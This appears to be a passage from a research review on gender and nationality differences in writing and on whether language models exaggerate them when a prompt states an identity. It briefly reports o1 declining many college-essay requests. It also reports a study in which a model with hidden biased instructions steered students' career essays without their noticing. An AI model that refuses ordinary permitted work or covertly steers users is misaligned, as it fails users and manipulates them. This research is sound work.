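A *d* of 0.24 means the two groups overlap almost completely. Liberman calculated that someone who guessed a writer's gender from how often the writer used articles would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By comparison, the difference in height between women and men has a *d* of about 1.3.

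The British texts show larger effects partly because they are so long. In a 300-word letter, chance makes the rate of articles vary by about 1.4 percentage points, twice the 0.7-point gap that Newman and colleagues found. In a 42,000-word text, it varies by only about 0.1 points. A *d* from whole books is therefore a poor baseline for cover letters. Researchers need to use human texts of the same length or compare the raw gaps in rates, which do not shrink in short texts.

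Small differences add up when a classifier combines many of them. With *k* independent features, each with an effect size of *d*, its accuracy would be Φ(*d*√*k* ÷ 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature with a *d* of 0.2 gives 54% accuracy, and a hundred give 84%. Real features overlap, so a classifier needs more of them to reach the same accuracy. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, identified the gender of 14,464 American Twitter users with 88% accuracy from the 10,000 most frequent words. Women used more emoticons, exclamation marks, "lol" and stretched spellings such as "nooo", and men used more swear words.

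Bamman and colleagues found no article or determiner among the strongest markers of gender on Twitter, but this does not necessarily contradict the British result. They tested how many women and men used each word at all, and practically everyone uses "the", so their test could not have detected a difference in how often women and men use it.

### Whether genre explains the difference

Writing differs much more by genre than by gender. Argamon and colleagues counted 928 pronouns per 10,000 words in fiction and 336 in nonfiction, a difference about five times as large as the one between women and men in either genre. Features that were more common in men's writing also tended to be more common in nonfiction, with a correlation of 0.56 for the 100 most frequent function words and 0.76 for the 100 most frequent sequences of word classes. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically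 Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, report that the same techniques recognised an author's gender about 80% of the time and distinguished fiction from nonfiction about 98% of the time.

Such a pattern can arise even if women and men write the same way within each genre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pronouns make up 10% of the words in diaries and 5% in political commentaries, whoever writes them. If women write 70 diaries for every 30 commentaries and men write 40 for every 60, women's texts will average 8.5% pronouns and men's 7%. Argamon and colleagues balanced their genres, but "fiction" and "social science" are broad categories, and women and men may write different kinds of text within each.

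Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, tested this explanation on 127 blog entries. About half were diary entries and half were "filter" entries, which comment on outside events, and women and men had written similar numbers of each. The researchers counted the pronouns that earlier work had linked to women and the determiners, numbers and quantifiers it had linked to men. Diaries contained more of the supposedly female features, and filters contained more of the supposedly male ones. The author's gender had no significant overall effect on either set. Some individual features differed by gender, but nearly as often in the opposite direction to the one earlier work predicted, with men using "you" more and women using more quantifiers.

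They also ran 66 of their entries through the Gender Genie, a website that guessed a writer's gender with a formula based on the British research. It was right 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they counted "female" as a guess of "diary" and "male" as a guess of "filter", it was right 61% of the time.

The study had about 63 entries per gender, so a gap in article use as large as the one Newman and colleagues found would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily hide it. Gender differences may therefore persist within a genre, but genre had the larger effect, since the same entries were enough to reveal it. Herring and Paolillo also cite an experiment by Janssen and Murachver (2004) in which topic affected students' language more than anything else. The students used more "female" features when they wrote about emotions and more "male" ones when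 they wrote about political debate.

Herring and Paolillo add that women still write more diary blogs than men, so women's and men's blogs do differ in practice. The right baseline depends on the request. When someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter, the genre is fixed, so the result should be compared with cover letters written by women and men. A gap measured across mixed genres would probably be too large, which would make a model that exaggerates gender differences look accurate.

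Even within a single genre, writers can have different purposes. *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* (Grieve, 2023) compared 130 newspaper columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two conservative British men of similar age and education who wrote for the same paper. A statistical analysis of 50 function words, given no information about authorship, placed 95% of Hague's columns on one side of a scale and 91% of Moore's on the other. A second analysis, of 66 of Biber's grammatical features, separated them equally well and suggested that they differed because Moore tended to tell stories, with past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while Hague tended to explain, with abstract nouns and long noun phrases.

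Grieve concludes that authors have recognisable styles mainly because they write in slightly different registers. Choosing between "trunk" and "boot" is a matter of dialect, because both words name the same part of a car. "The" has no such alternative, so a writer who uses it less is usually doing something different with the text, such as telling a story. The best-documented gender differences in English are in the rates of pronouns and determiners, which likewise usually depend on the kind of text being written. Grieve's evidence comes from two male columnists, so it cannot show that register also explains the differences between women and men, but together with the blog study it makes register a plausible explanation for much of them.

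Averages also hide the variety among women. When Bamman and colleagues grouped Twitter users by vocabulary alone, they found many distinct styles. Some groups were mostly one gender but used words in ways that contradicted that gender's average. Users whose gender a classifier got wrong had fewer contacts of their own gender.

### Lakoff's "women's language"

The best-known description of a female style in English, the linguist Robin Lakoff's *Language and Woman's Place* (1975), is older than these counts. Lakoff drew on her own intuitions and on speech she had heard. She argued that American women learn to avoid strong swearing and to use hedges ("sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), the intensifier "so", adjectives such as "adorable", precise names for colours, very polite requests and unusually correct grammar. She thought these habits made a speaker sound uncertain, so that society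 taught women to speak this way and then took them less seriously for it.

Later counts support part of the list. According to the review in *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* (Park, Yaden and colleagues, 2016), women use more intensifiers and more hedges such as "maybe", and men swear more. Bamman and colleagues found that "darn" was more typical of women on Twitter, while stronger swear words were mostly more typical of men. The claim about correct grammar does not hold for casual writing online, where women used more spellings such as "u" and "ur".

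Park and colleagues also measured how often 52,401 Facebook users used each of 1,281 groups of related words. The average difference between women and men was small (*d* = 0.12). One of the largest differences (*d* = 0.55) was for a group that included "adorable" and "cute", as Lakoff would have expected. That group also included "baby" and "puppy", so some of the difference is in subject matter.

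Women use some of the forms Lakoff described more often than men do, but the evidence does not show that they write with less confidence, so her explanation has less support than her list. Argamon and colleagues note that linguists disagree about tag questions, which some interpret as a way of controlling a conversation. In a second sample of more than 15,000 Facebook users, Park and colleagues found that women's language was warmer than men's and slightly more assertive. Their measure was indirect, because they scored each group of words for assertiveness using the personality tests of the people who used it most. An earlier review of many studies had found men's language more assertive, especially in discussions of impersonal topics.

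### What readers believe

Readers often expect larger differences than the counts show. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova and colleagues, 2016) and *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2017), people guessed facts about writers from their tweets. They relied on some cues that were wrong and others that were real but weaker than they assumed. "Cute" is a weak cue, since even the Facebook word group that contains it would identify a writer's gender only about 61% of the time. Bamman and colleagues cite a study of 184,000 Twitter accounts in which software predicted gender more accurately than human judges.

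Beliefs about gender cannot explain every reaction to a text. In earlier experiments that Park and colleagues describe, judges who did not know the writers' gender rated women's language as nicer and more intellectual, and men's as stronger and more aggressive. Real differences in wording can thus affect how readers see a writer. But readers also mistake a register for a kind of person, and so do language models, several of which attributed a 17-year-old's formal exam answer to an adult in the three-text case study by Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*

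A letter that readers think sounds like a woman's may exaggerate how women write, so readers' ratings cannot serve as the baseline for how real people write.

### Country, variety of English and first language

Gender differences also depend on the language. Nearly all the counts above are of English, where women and men use the same words at different rates. According to *Language and Gender*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture notes, women and men traditionally use different words for some of the same things in Japanese, and the women's nouns often begin with the polite prefix "o-". Gaps measured in English therefore can't be used to predict gender differences in letters that a model writes in Japanese.

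A model can take "I am from Nigeria" as information about the writer's country, variety of English and first language. Nigeria has its own customs for letters and job applications, and Nigerian English has its own vocabulary and idioms. But a Nigerian's first language might be Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo or English, and a Nigerian who grew up in London may write British English. A study that labels its human texts only by country does not separate these three factors.

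First-language transfer happens when habits from a writer's first language carry over into a second. Japanese, Korean and Chinese have no articles, so a writer may produce "I tested sample in laboratory" instead of "I tested the sample in the laboratory". Writers in these languages also often name the topic before commenting on it, which can lead to "This machine, I used for two years" instead of the more usual English "I used this machine for two years". Fluent writers seldom make such errors, but they may still use fewer articles or begin more sentences with phrases such as "As for the results".

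Transfer from a writer's first language can look like an effect of gender. In the English counts, women tend to use few articles, as do writers whose first language has none. A formula based on native speakers' texts might therefore label a Korean man's letter as written by a woman. Comparisons of women and men should use writers with the same first language.

Native-language identification is the task of recognising a writer's first language from a text in another language. Researchers train a classifier on texts by writers whose first languages are known. Early systems used essays by language students, whose errors revealed their first languages. Published research is harder to classify because its writers are fluent and editors have corrected it, so the classifier must rely on subtler preferences in how they write.

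### Fading first-language signals

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) used this task to check whether such preferences are disappearing. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 1,600 abstracts of scientific papers from eight groups (American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean). They then tested the models on 1,200 abstracts from computational linguistics, with 50 per group from each of three periods. The first period ends with 2015, before neural machine translation became widely available. The second ends with 2022, before GPT-4, and the third ends with 2025.

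The Qwen classifier was right 73% of the time in the first period, 65% in the second and 63% in the third. Guessing would give 12.5%. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and Gemma showed the same pattern. The table gives Qwen's F1 score for several groups. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a group's texts and rarely assigns other groups' texts to that group.

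| Group | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British English | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Korean | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| All eight groups | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The groups' use of grammatical features also converged. Japanese, Korean and Chinese authors at first used fewer articles than European authors, but the gap had narrowed by the last period because the Europeans' rate had fallen sharply. Chinese authors remained easy to recognise. Utami and Sasano suggest that these authors may use Chinese models, which could change their English differently, but have no data on which tools anyone used.

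Utami and Sasano estimated each author's native language by inferring a country from the author's name and university, then assigning that country's main language. A researcher with a Chinese name who works in China therefore counts as a native speaker of Chinese. The classifiers could also draw on an abstract's content as well as its style. An abstract about parsing Japanese probably has a Japanese author, so accuracy would fall if such papers became rarer, even if style stayed the same. Content is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since accuracy also fell when language models reworded the same abstracts. But the evidence that writing tools caused the decline over time is circumstantial, and the clearest drop came before ChatGPT was released.

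If the decline is real, the human baseline for nationality depends on when people wrote the texts. A model that reproduces the 2010 gap between Japanese and American writers would exaggerate the 2025 gap. Newer texts may not be a better baseline, because language models may have helped write them, and the model under test would then be compared partly with the output of other models.

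## Experiments that state the writer's gender

If a model accurately reproduced the gender differences in human writing, stating the writer's gender would change a cover letter only slightly. Several teams have put gender words into prompts and measured how the output changed, but in some of their experiments the word describes the reader or the person being written about instead of the writer.

Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2023), in *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?*, aimed to make ChatGPT answer from a female, male or neutral perspective in English and German. They used the May 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3.5. Their prompts included "What is a good female professor?" and a request to "write an article about a female professor who won a prize". Other versions of these prompts replaced "female" with "male" or, in English, left the gender out. In both prompts the gender word describes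 the professor. The writer of the article is a university press office with no stated gender.

The team ran these two prompts ten times for each perspective and language. They counted words that earlier research on job advertisements had linked to women, such as "support", or to men, such as "intellect". The English articles about prize-winning women contained 13 of the 52 words linked to men, the most of any perspective, and 10 of the 50 words linked to women, the fewest. The articles barely differed in length. With ten answers per version, a difference of a few words could easily be due to chance.

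Content changed more. When asked why people should become professors, ChatGPT wrote about intellectual freedom, the joy of teaching and job security. When asked why women or men should, it mentioned none of these and wrote about gender equality, using the same argument for both. In one answer, it wrote that there were unfortunately too few male professors. Urchs and colleagues suspect that post-training had overcorrected the model, although they ran this prompt only once per version.

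In a summary of the study under the same title, Urchs (2024) adds that settings less formal than university communications might produce more bias. After an unannounced update during the study, ChatGPT wrote templates with gaps to fill in instead of complete articles about prize-winners. Answers from different dates may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Words for women and words for men

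In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked models to write as a person of a stated gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined three genders with five racial or ethnic groups and collected 90 responses for each of the 15 combinations from both GPT-3.5 (in December 2022) and GPT-4 (in May 2023). This produced 2,700 short descriptions, some in the first person and some in the third.

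The team then looked for marked words, which occur significantly more often in portraits of one group than in portraits of a group that society treats as the default, here men and white people. They tested each word's log-odds ratio at the 5% significance level. The table lists some of the words that distinguished each gender in GPT-4's portraits.

| Stated gender | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
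| Man | beard, jawline, shirt, broad, muscular, sports, tall, jeans, a |
| Woman | delicate, petite, beauty, grace, figure, curves, modest, jewelry |
| Nonbinary person | gender, identity, norms, expectations, androgynous, societal |

Nearly all the words in the women's and men's lists describe bodies and clothes, so the lists differ mainly in content. A request to describe oneself invites such details, while a cover letter would have little room for them. The lists also differ somewhat in style, since "delicate" and "petite" have a different tone from "small". The men's list includes the article "a", which matches human writing, where men use more articles than women. The content could also explain this, because any description that mentions a beard, a shirt and a broad build needs more articles.

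Cheng and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell each group's portraits from all the others, after removing pronouns and explicit references to gender and race. Average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. These figures are hard to interpret because, with 15 groups of equal size, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time.

The study compares the models with human writers only on race, so it has no human baseline for gender. The human texts came from an earlier study, in which Black and white Americans answered the same kind of prompt by describing themselves or an imagined person of a stated race. Cheng and colleagues counted how many words in both sets of texts appeared on published lists of stereotypes about the two groups. Both models used more of these words than people did, but only flattering ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used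 more of the words listed for Black people in its portraits of white people than in those of Black people, so the lists are a poor measure of stereotyping.

### A different story, perhaps in the same register

College application essays can vary more in structure than self-descriptions can. In *AI constructs gendered struggle narratives*, Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) made 160 requests for essays of about 300 words, half to OpenAI's free GPT-4o model and half to its paid o1 model. Each prompt either gave no gender or stated one of six: male, female, transgender male, transgender female, genderqueer or non-binary. Some prompts were in the first person ("I am a transgender male high school student"), and others asked for an essay that a student could use. The team also varied the essay question and whether the prompt listed the applicant's interests.

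GPT-4o wrote all 80 essays it was asked for. The o1 model responded to 22 of its 80 requests with a refusal or advice instead of an essay. These included 19 of the 40 first-person requests, which most resembled those of a real applicant. Three coders, who did not know which prompt had produced which essay, recorded 18 features of the story and its emotional tone in the 138 essays.

Of the 30 essays for transgender applicants, 28 were about overcoming how society views or treats the writer. This theme was rare in essays for applicants of unstated gender and fell in between for male and female applicants. It was somewhat more common for women than for men, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between the two. The overall effect of gender on this theme was very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.000000003). Gender also affected how often essays described helping a community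 to which the writer belonged (p = 0.002). Nine of the 10 essays for genderqueer applicants did so.

The only effect of gender on anything like style was a difference in overall emotional tone (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence because the team tested 18 features against five properties of the prompts. The Bonferroni threshold for those 90 tests is about 0.0006, and only the first result, on society's treatment of the writer, has a p-value below it.

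Stating a gender therefore changed the content of the essays and probably their structure. An essay about overcoming prejudice might open with a hostile remark, build to a confrontation and end in self-acceptance, while an essay about learning the trombone would be structured differently. The coders did not record sentence length, formality or grammar, so the register may have stayed the same.

A researcher could separate the two kinds of change by giving the model the same facts and outline in every prompt and varying only the gender. Any difference in grammar then could not come from the plot.

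Real transgender applicants may also write about prejudice more often than others. Fitzsimons and colleagues had no human essays to compare with the models', so their audit cannot show whether 28 out of 30 is an exaggeration. A Cornell study of college essays does make that kind of comparison.

### Measures that depend less on the subject

Abstraction is one feature of style that might reveal a stereotype even when a text makes no stereotyped claim. Psychologists have found that people tend to describe behaviour they expect from a group in abstract terms ("he is punctual") and behaviour that surprises them in concrete terms ("he arrived at nine"). They call this the linguistic expectancy bias.

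Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for it in six open models, three from the Llama 3 family and three from Qwen 2.5. They used three measures:

- Concreteness is the average rating of a text's words, from 1 to 5, for how far they refer to things that people can perceive.
- Specificity, also from 1 to 5, reflects how precise a word is. "Poodle" is more specific than "dog".
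- Negation is the proportion of words such as "not".

The models wrote short texts about a person who belonged to a stated group and had a stated attribute. The attribute matched a stereotype of the group (a German who is always on time), contradicted it, or was unrelated to it (a German who hates mice). The 710 combinations of group and stereotype came from Reddit users who named stereotypes that were true of themselves. Each model wrote as an ordinary assistant and as 11 personas.

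The personas made little difference to how concrete or specific the texts were. For stereotyped attributes, the concreteness of Llama 3.1 70B's texts was 3.00 as an assistant, 2.84 on average as a political persona such as a socialist, and 3.00 as a member of a generation such as a millennial. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 2.99, 2.95 and 2.98. Negations appeared almost only when the prompt contained one, and the models did not write differently about millennials when playing a millennial. But the personas did change the wording. Their texts scored between 0.36 and 0.51 against the assistant's on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1.

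The models described expected and unexpected behaviour about equally abstractly. Expectancy bias is the difference between the two, so by this test the models showed little or no bias. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract and therefore stereotyped, which goes further than their measurements allow. The human texts were slightly more concrete, at 3.35, but they were short Reddit comments in which people described themselves, a different genre.

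None of the 11 personas had a stated gender. Gender appeared only among the groups that the models wrote about, so the experiment does not rule out that the writer's gender affects abstraction. It shows that a persona can change many of a text's words while barely changing a measurable feature of its style.

*Identity by Design?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues, includes a writer with a stated gender. The researchers used a system in which several copies of a model play different roles. One copy, the "psychologist", writes character profiles for the others, such as a project manager and a group of experts. The prompt described the psychologist as male, female or non-binary, or left the gender open. The team used 13 models to produce 42,045 profiles. A program scored each profile for polarity, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and for subjectivity, from 0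 (factual) to 1 (opinionated).

| Profiles | Polarity | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by a female psychologist | 0.117 | 0.457 |
| Experts, by a male psychologist | 0.115 | 0.455 |
| Experts, by a non-binary psychologist | 0.122 | 0.454 |
| Experts, by a psychologist of unstated gender | 0.115 | 0.451 |
| All roles, by Llama 3.3 70B | 0.168 | 0.520 |
| All roles, by Qwen3 8B | 0.048 | 0.392 |

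Figures from Rampazzo and colleagues suggest that the psychologist's gender hardly affects the tone of the profiles, although the researchers conclude that it does. In their table, the difference in polarity between the two models is dozens of times the difference between a female and a male psychologist. The paper's significance tests compare models, roles and psychological theories, but not female and male psychologists.

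The psychologist's gender had a larger effect on whether the profiles described men or women. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified 76% of the experts as women when the psychologist was a man, and 48% when the psychologist was a woman. Profiles of men contained more different adjectives than profiles of women when the psychologist's gender was unspecified (52 against 39 per profile), but fewer when the psychologist was a man (42 against 47). These counts are not corrected for length, and longer profiles contain more adjectives.

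### How the wording of the cue changes the result

The strength of a stereotype also depends on how the prompt conveys the writer's identity. Lutz and colleagues tested this by combining the three prompt formats from their review (direct, third-person and interview) with three kinds of cue: a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), a phrase worded like a form entry ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of gender and race, with 100 answers for each combination and wording.

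After deleting words that repeated the prompt, the team counted marked words using Cheng and colleagues' method. They also measured semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of texts written for the same group. A low value means the group's texts are similar. Nonbinary personas had the most marked words and the lowest diversity, while male personas had the fewest marked words and were among the most diverse.

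In all five models, names produced fewer marked words than labels did, and interviews produced fewer than direct instructions. Names and interviews also made the texts within a group more varied overall, with exceptions in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The team then used a regression to estimate how much the number of marked words varied between groups under each kind of prompt, measured as a standard deviation, which would be zero if every group had the same number. The table gives estimates for self-descriptions, calculated from the published coefficients. The last column assumes, as the regression does, that the effects of names and interviews can be added together.

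| Model | Direct instruction with label | Name instead of label | Interview instead of direct instruction | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 12.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.7 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 3.3 |

Either change removed roughly 40 to 60% of the unevenness. Neither the third-person format nor a simple rephrasing of the prompt made a significant difference, so rewording alone does not explain the improvement. Larger models did not do better. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were the most stereotyped of the five, and the small OLMo 2 7B was the least.

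A name might reduce stereotyping only because it is a weaker cue. A model unaffected by "Ms." would write the same way for women and men and would score perfectly on this test. In another experiment, the team had the models answer survey questions as members of each group and compared the answers with those of real Americans. In OLMo 2 7B, whose answers came closest, combining a label with the interview format reduced the average distance from real opinions from 0.14 to 0.12, where random answers would score 0.25. Names left it at 0.14 in every format. The interview format thus seems to reduce stereotyping while still conveying the group, and the evidence for names is weaker. Some surnames that are common among Black Americans also led models to invent residents of France.

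Lutz and colleagues provide the best evidence that prompt design can reduce the effect of a stated identity, but they largely did not measure style. The marked words for white women include "blonde" and "yoga", and those for white men include "stubble" and "beer". An interview prompt evidently makes such details rarer, but it may or may not make sentence structure or formality more alike across groups. The regression pools gender with race, so it does not show how much of the improvement concerns gender. They also tested only persona prompts, not identity prompts or requests signed with a first name.

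### When the gender word describes the reader

The clearest evidence of a change in tone comes from an experiment that varied the reader's gender. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They used paired prompts such as "Write a persuasive message asking my female coworker to swap lunch shifts with me" and the same request with "male" in place of "female". Of the 300 pairs, 150 asked for messages and 150 asked for political arguments for a female or male audience.

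Another model, GPT-4o, compared the two texts in each pair on 19 categories of persuasive language, such as politeness, directness and appeals to emotion. Its scores ran from −3 to 3, depending on which text had more of the quality. Because model judges can favour whichever text comes first, the researchers had GPT-4o score every pair twice, in both orders, and combined the scores:

ε = ½ (ε₁ − ε₂)

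Here ε₁ is the score with the text for a woman first, and ε₂ the score with the text for a man first. If GPT-4o gives 2 for warmth in the first order and −1 in the second, the combined score is 1.5, so the woman's text is warmer. The average over all *n* pairs gives the difference for category *j*, and the sum of the 19 differences, ignoring their signs, gives the model's total gap:

D*ⱼ* = (ε₁*ⱼ* + … + ε*ₙⱼ*) ÷ *n*

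G = |D₁| + |D₂| + … + |D₁₉|

In the second formula, the first subscript of ε is the number of the pair. The total gap is useful for ranking models but has no natural scale. Random variation can only increase it, because a negative difference adds as much to the total as a positive one of the same size. Overlapping categories such as "communal", "relational" and "affectionate" also add the same warmth to the total several times.

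The models all followed a similar pattern, writing more affectionate, polite and emotional messages to women and more direct, logic-based messages to men. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B wrote an invitation to a sibling to learn a language, the version for a brother described it as a "game-changer" for their careers, while the version for a sister offered "quality time together". The total gap between messages to women and men was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1. Ten models showed the same tendencies in political arguments. The other three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.1, refused too many of these requests, so the team excluded them.

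To check the judge, Pauli and colleagues replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in Llama 3.3's texts with neutral ones. The new category differences correlated almost perfectly with the old ones (0.99). A judge from another company gave similar results (0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments), and human readers also found the texts for women warmer. When the team asked GPT-5-mini to answer in 15 further languages, the differences were mostly in the same direction as in English. They tested only this model in those languages, so other models may behave differently.

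These results don't show that the models also write more warmly when the writer is a woman. A model may have learned how people address women without having learned how women write. In a woman's letter to a male manager, for example, a model that followed stereotypes about readers would write more directly, while one that followed stereotypes about writers would write more warmly. Pauli and colleagues relate their results to Lakoff's work and other research on how women speak, but their prompts never state the sender's gender. An experiment that varied the writer's and reader's genders independently could measure each effect and show whether one depends on the other.

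### From the model's text to a human writer's

People often edit what a model writes, and might remove a gendered tone before anyone else reads it. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether people do this by asking 123 university students to write a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. One group of students wrote without AI, another used Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions, and a third used the same model with hidden instructions to steer women and men towards stereotyped careers.

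A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic (about goals, independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation). An essay's agency score is the proportion of agentic sentences. The researchers also checked whether the graduate's gender makes up more than 60% of American workers in the recommended job.

| Students' assistance | Agency, essays about men | Agency, essays about women | Gap | Stereotyped job |
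|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.03 | 39% |
| Biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.24 | 71% |

The biased model doubled the gap that students produced on their own, almost entirely by lowering the scores of essays about women. Without students, the same instructions had produced a gap of 0.34, so the bias was weaker in the students' essays. The scores do not distinguish sentences that students copied from those they wrote themselves. The neutral model may have reduced the students' own stereotyping, but groups of about 20 essays per gender were too small to establish this.

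Hossain and colleagues deliberately made the model biased, and the stated gender was that of the person being written about, not the writer. With neutral instructions, the model's own essays had no significant gender gap in agency (0.02). The experiment therefore shows that gendered language supplied by a model can remain in a text when a human writer is involved, but not that ordinary chatbots make people's writing more gendered.

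None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions, so they seem not to have noticed the bias. They rated the model's influence on their writing at 3.9 on a five-point scale, slightly below the 4.1 that users of the neutral model gave.

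## Experiments that state the writer's nationality or first language

Fewer experiments have tested the effect of a stated nationality on style than the effect of a stated gender. Most of those below cover only a few countries or attach the nationality to something other than the writer, such as the reader of a story. None of them uses the simplest kind of identity prompt, such as "I am from South Korea, write my cover letter". Two of them improve on most of the gender experiments by comparing the models with real people from the same groups.

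### Reddit users from 14 places

Malik, Jiang and Chai (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B write Reddit comments using 35 personas: 14 places, 10 professions, 7 political positions and 4 generations. For each persona, the researchers chose a matching subreddit (a forum within Reddit), such as r/Mumbai, and collected 100 posts with 10 real comments on each. The models then wrote 10 comments on each post. In a typical prompt, the researchers told the model to take the role of "a person from New York City" and to stay true to that role's language style, so they explicitly asked for a difference in style.

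To compare the comments, the team used a program that scores a text on 768 style attributes, each with a description such as "The author is using a playful style". They kept the 20 highest-scoring attributes of each comment. A statistical technique then reduced the 768 attributes to eight broad styles by finding those that tend to occur together. ChatGPT named the styles Cheerful, Simple, Judgmental, Inquiry, Analytical, Direct, Unenthusiastic and Professional. Simple dominated everywhere, so the team dropped it and rescaled the other seven to add up to 1. The styles also capture some content. Judgmental, for instance, partly reflects whether a comment uses "words indicating poverty".

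The table shows the share of the Cheerful style for half of the places.

| Place | Real comments | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mumbai | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| South Korea | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| London | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| New York City | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Singapore | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
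| Texas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

When GPT-3.5 wrote as a Parisian, its comments were nearly three times as cheerful as real comments on the Paris subreddit. Its comments were more cheerful than real ones for 12 of the 14 places, all except Canada and Singapore. GPT-3.5 also enlarged the differences between places. Paris's cheerfulness score exceeds London's by 0.11 in the real comments and by 0.24 in GPT-3.5's, a gap 2.2 times as large. Straight lines fitted to the published figures for all 14 places have slopes of 2.2 for GPT-3.5, 2.0 for Mixtral and 1.5 for Llama. A slope of 1 would mean that the model matched the real differences.

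The persona may not be the cause, however, because the models wrote as Parisians only when commenting on Paris posts, and likewise for the other places. Malik and colleagues also had the models comment on the same posts without any persona. For Mumbai, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between GPT-3.5's comments with and without the persona was only 0.04. The Cheerful share without the persona must therefore have been at least 0.53, far above the 0.32 of real commenters, so most of the extra cheerfulness came from GPT-3.5's default style for such posts. The divergence was below 0.2 in 12 of the 14 places, so telling GPT-3.5 where the writer came from usually changed these broad styles only modestly.

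A subreddit is also a weak stand-in for a nationality. Tourists, emigrants and foreign residents can post in r/korea. Malik and colleagues note that Reddit users tend to be younger and more technically minded than the general population. Nine of the 14 places are cities or an American state. None of the personas has a stated gender, so the study cannot show whether place or gender affects style more.

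### Why the divergence scores mislead

Malik and colleagues use the same Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's comments are from real ones, with higher scores meaning further away. For comments written as Parisians, GPT-3.5 scores 8.78 and Llama scores 0.29. Most of this thirtyfold difference comes from how the formula treats zeros.

Each style contributes P × log(P ÷ Q) to the score, where P is its share in the real comments and Q is its share in the model's. The researchers add a tiny constant to every share to keep zeros from making the score infinite. The paper does not give the constant's value, but 10⁻¹⁰ reproduces the published scores. The contributions below show how much the constant affects the score for the persona "a liberal". They are newly calculated from the published shares, first with 10⁻¹⁰ and then with 10⁻⁶.

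| Style | Real comments | Mixtral | Contribution (10⁻¹⁰) | Contribution (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental | 0.4113 | 0.4955 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Inquiry | 0.0329 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Analytical | 0.1068 | 0.0395 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Direct | 0.3823 | 0 | 8.44 | 4.91 |
| Professional | 0.0667 | 0.4650 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 8.98 | 5.16 |

Mixtral scored zero for Inquiry and Direct, although both styles appear in the real comments, and these two account for practically the whole of the published 8.98. The table omits Cheerful and Unenthusiastic, which have a share of zero in both sets of comments and add nothing to the score. With the larger constant the score falls to about 5.2, although the comments are the same. In general,

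score = *A* + *Z* × log(1 ÷ ε)

where ε is the constant, *Z* is the combined real share of the styles that the model scored zero, and *A* does not depend on ε. For Mixtral's liberals, *Z* is 0.415, so every tenfold reduction in ε adds about 0.96 to the score. Nothing about the comments determines the right value of ε, so the size of the score is arbitrary.

The zeros are probably small shares that the software discarded, since the smallest share above zero in any of the paper's comparisons with real comments is 0.0089. If Mixtral's shares for Inquiry and Direct were each 0.01 instead of zero, its score would be about 1.3.

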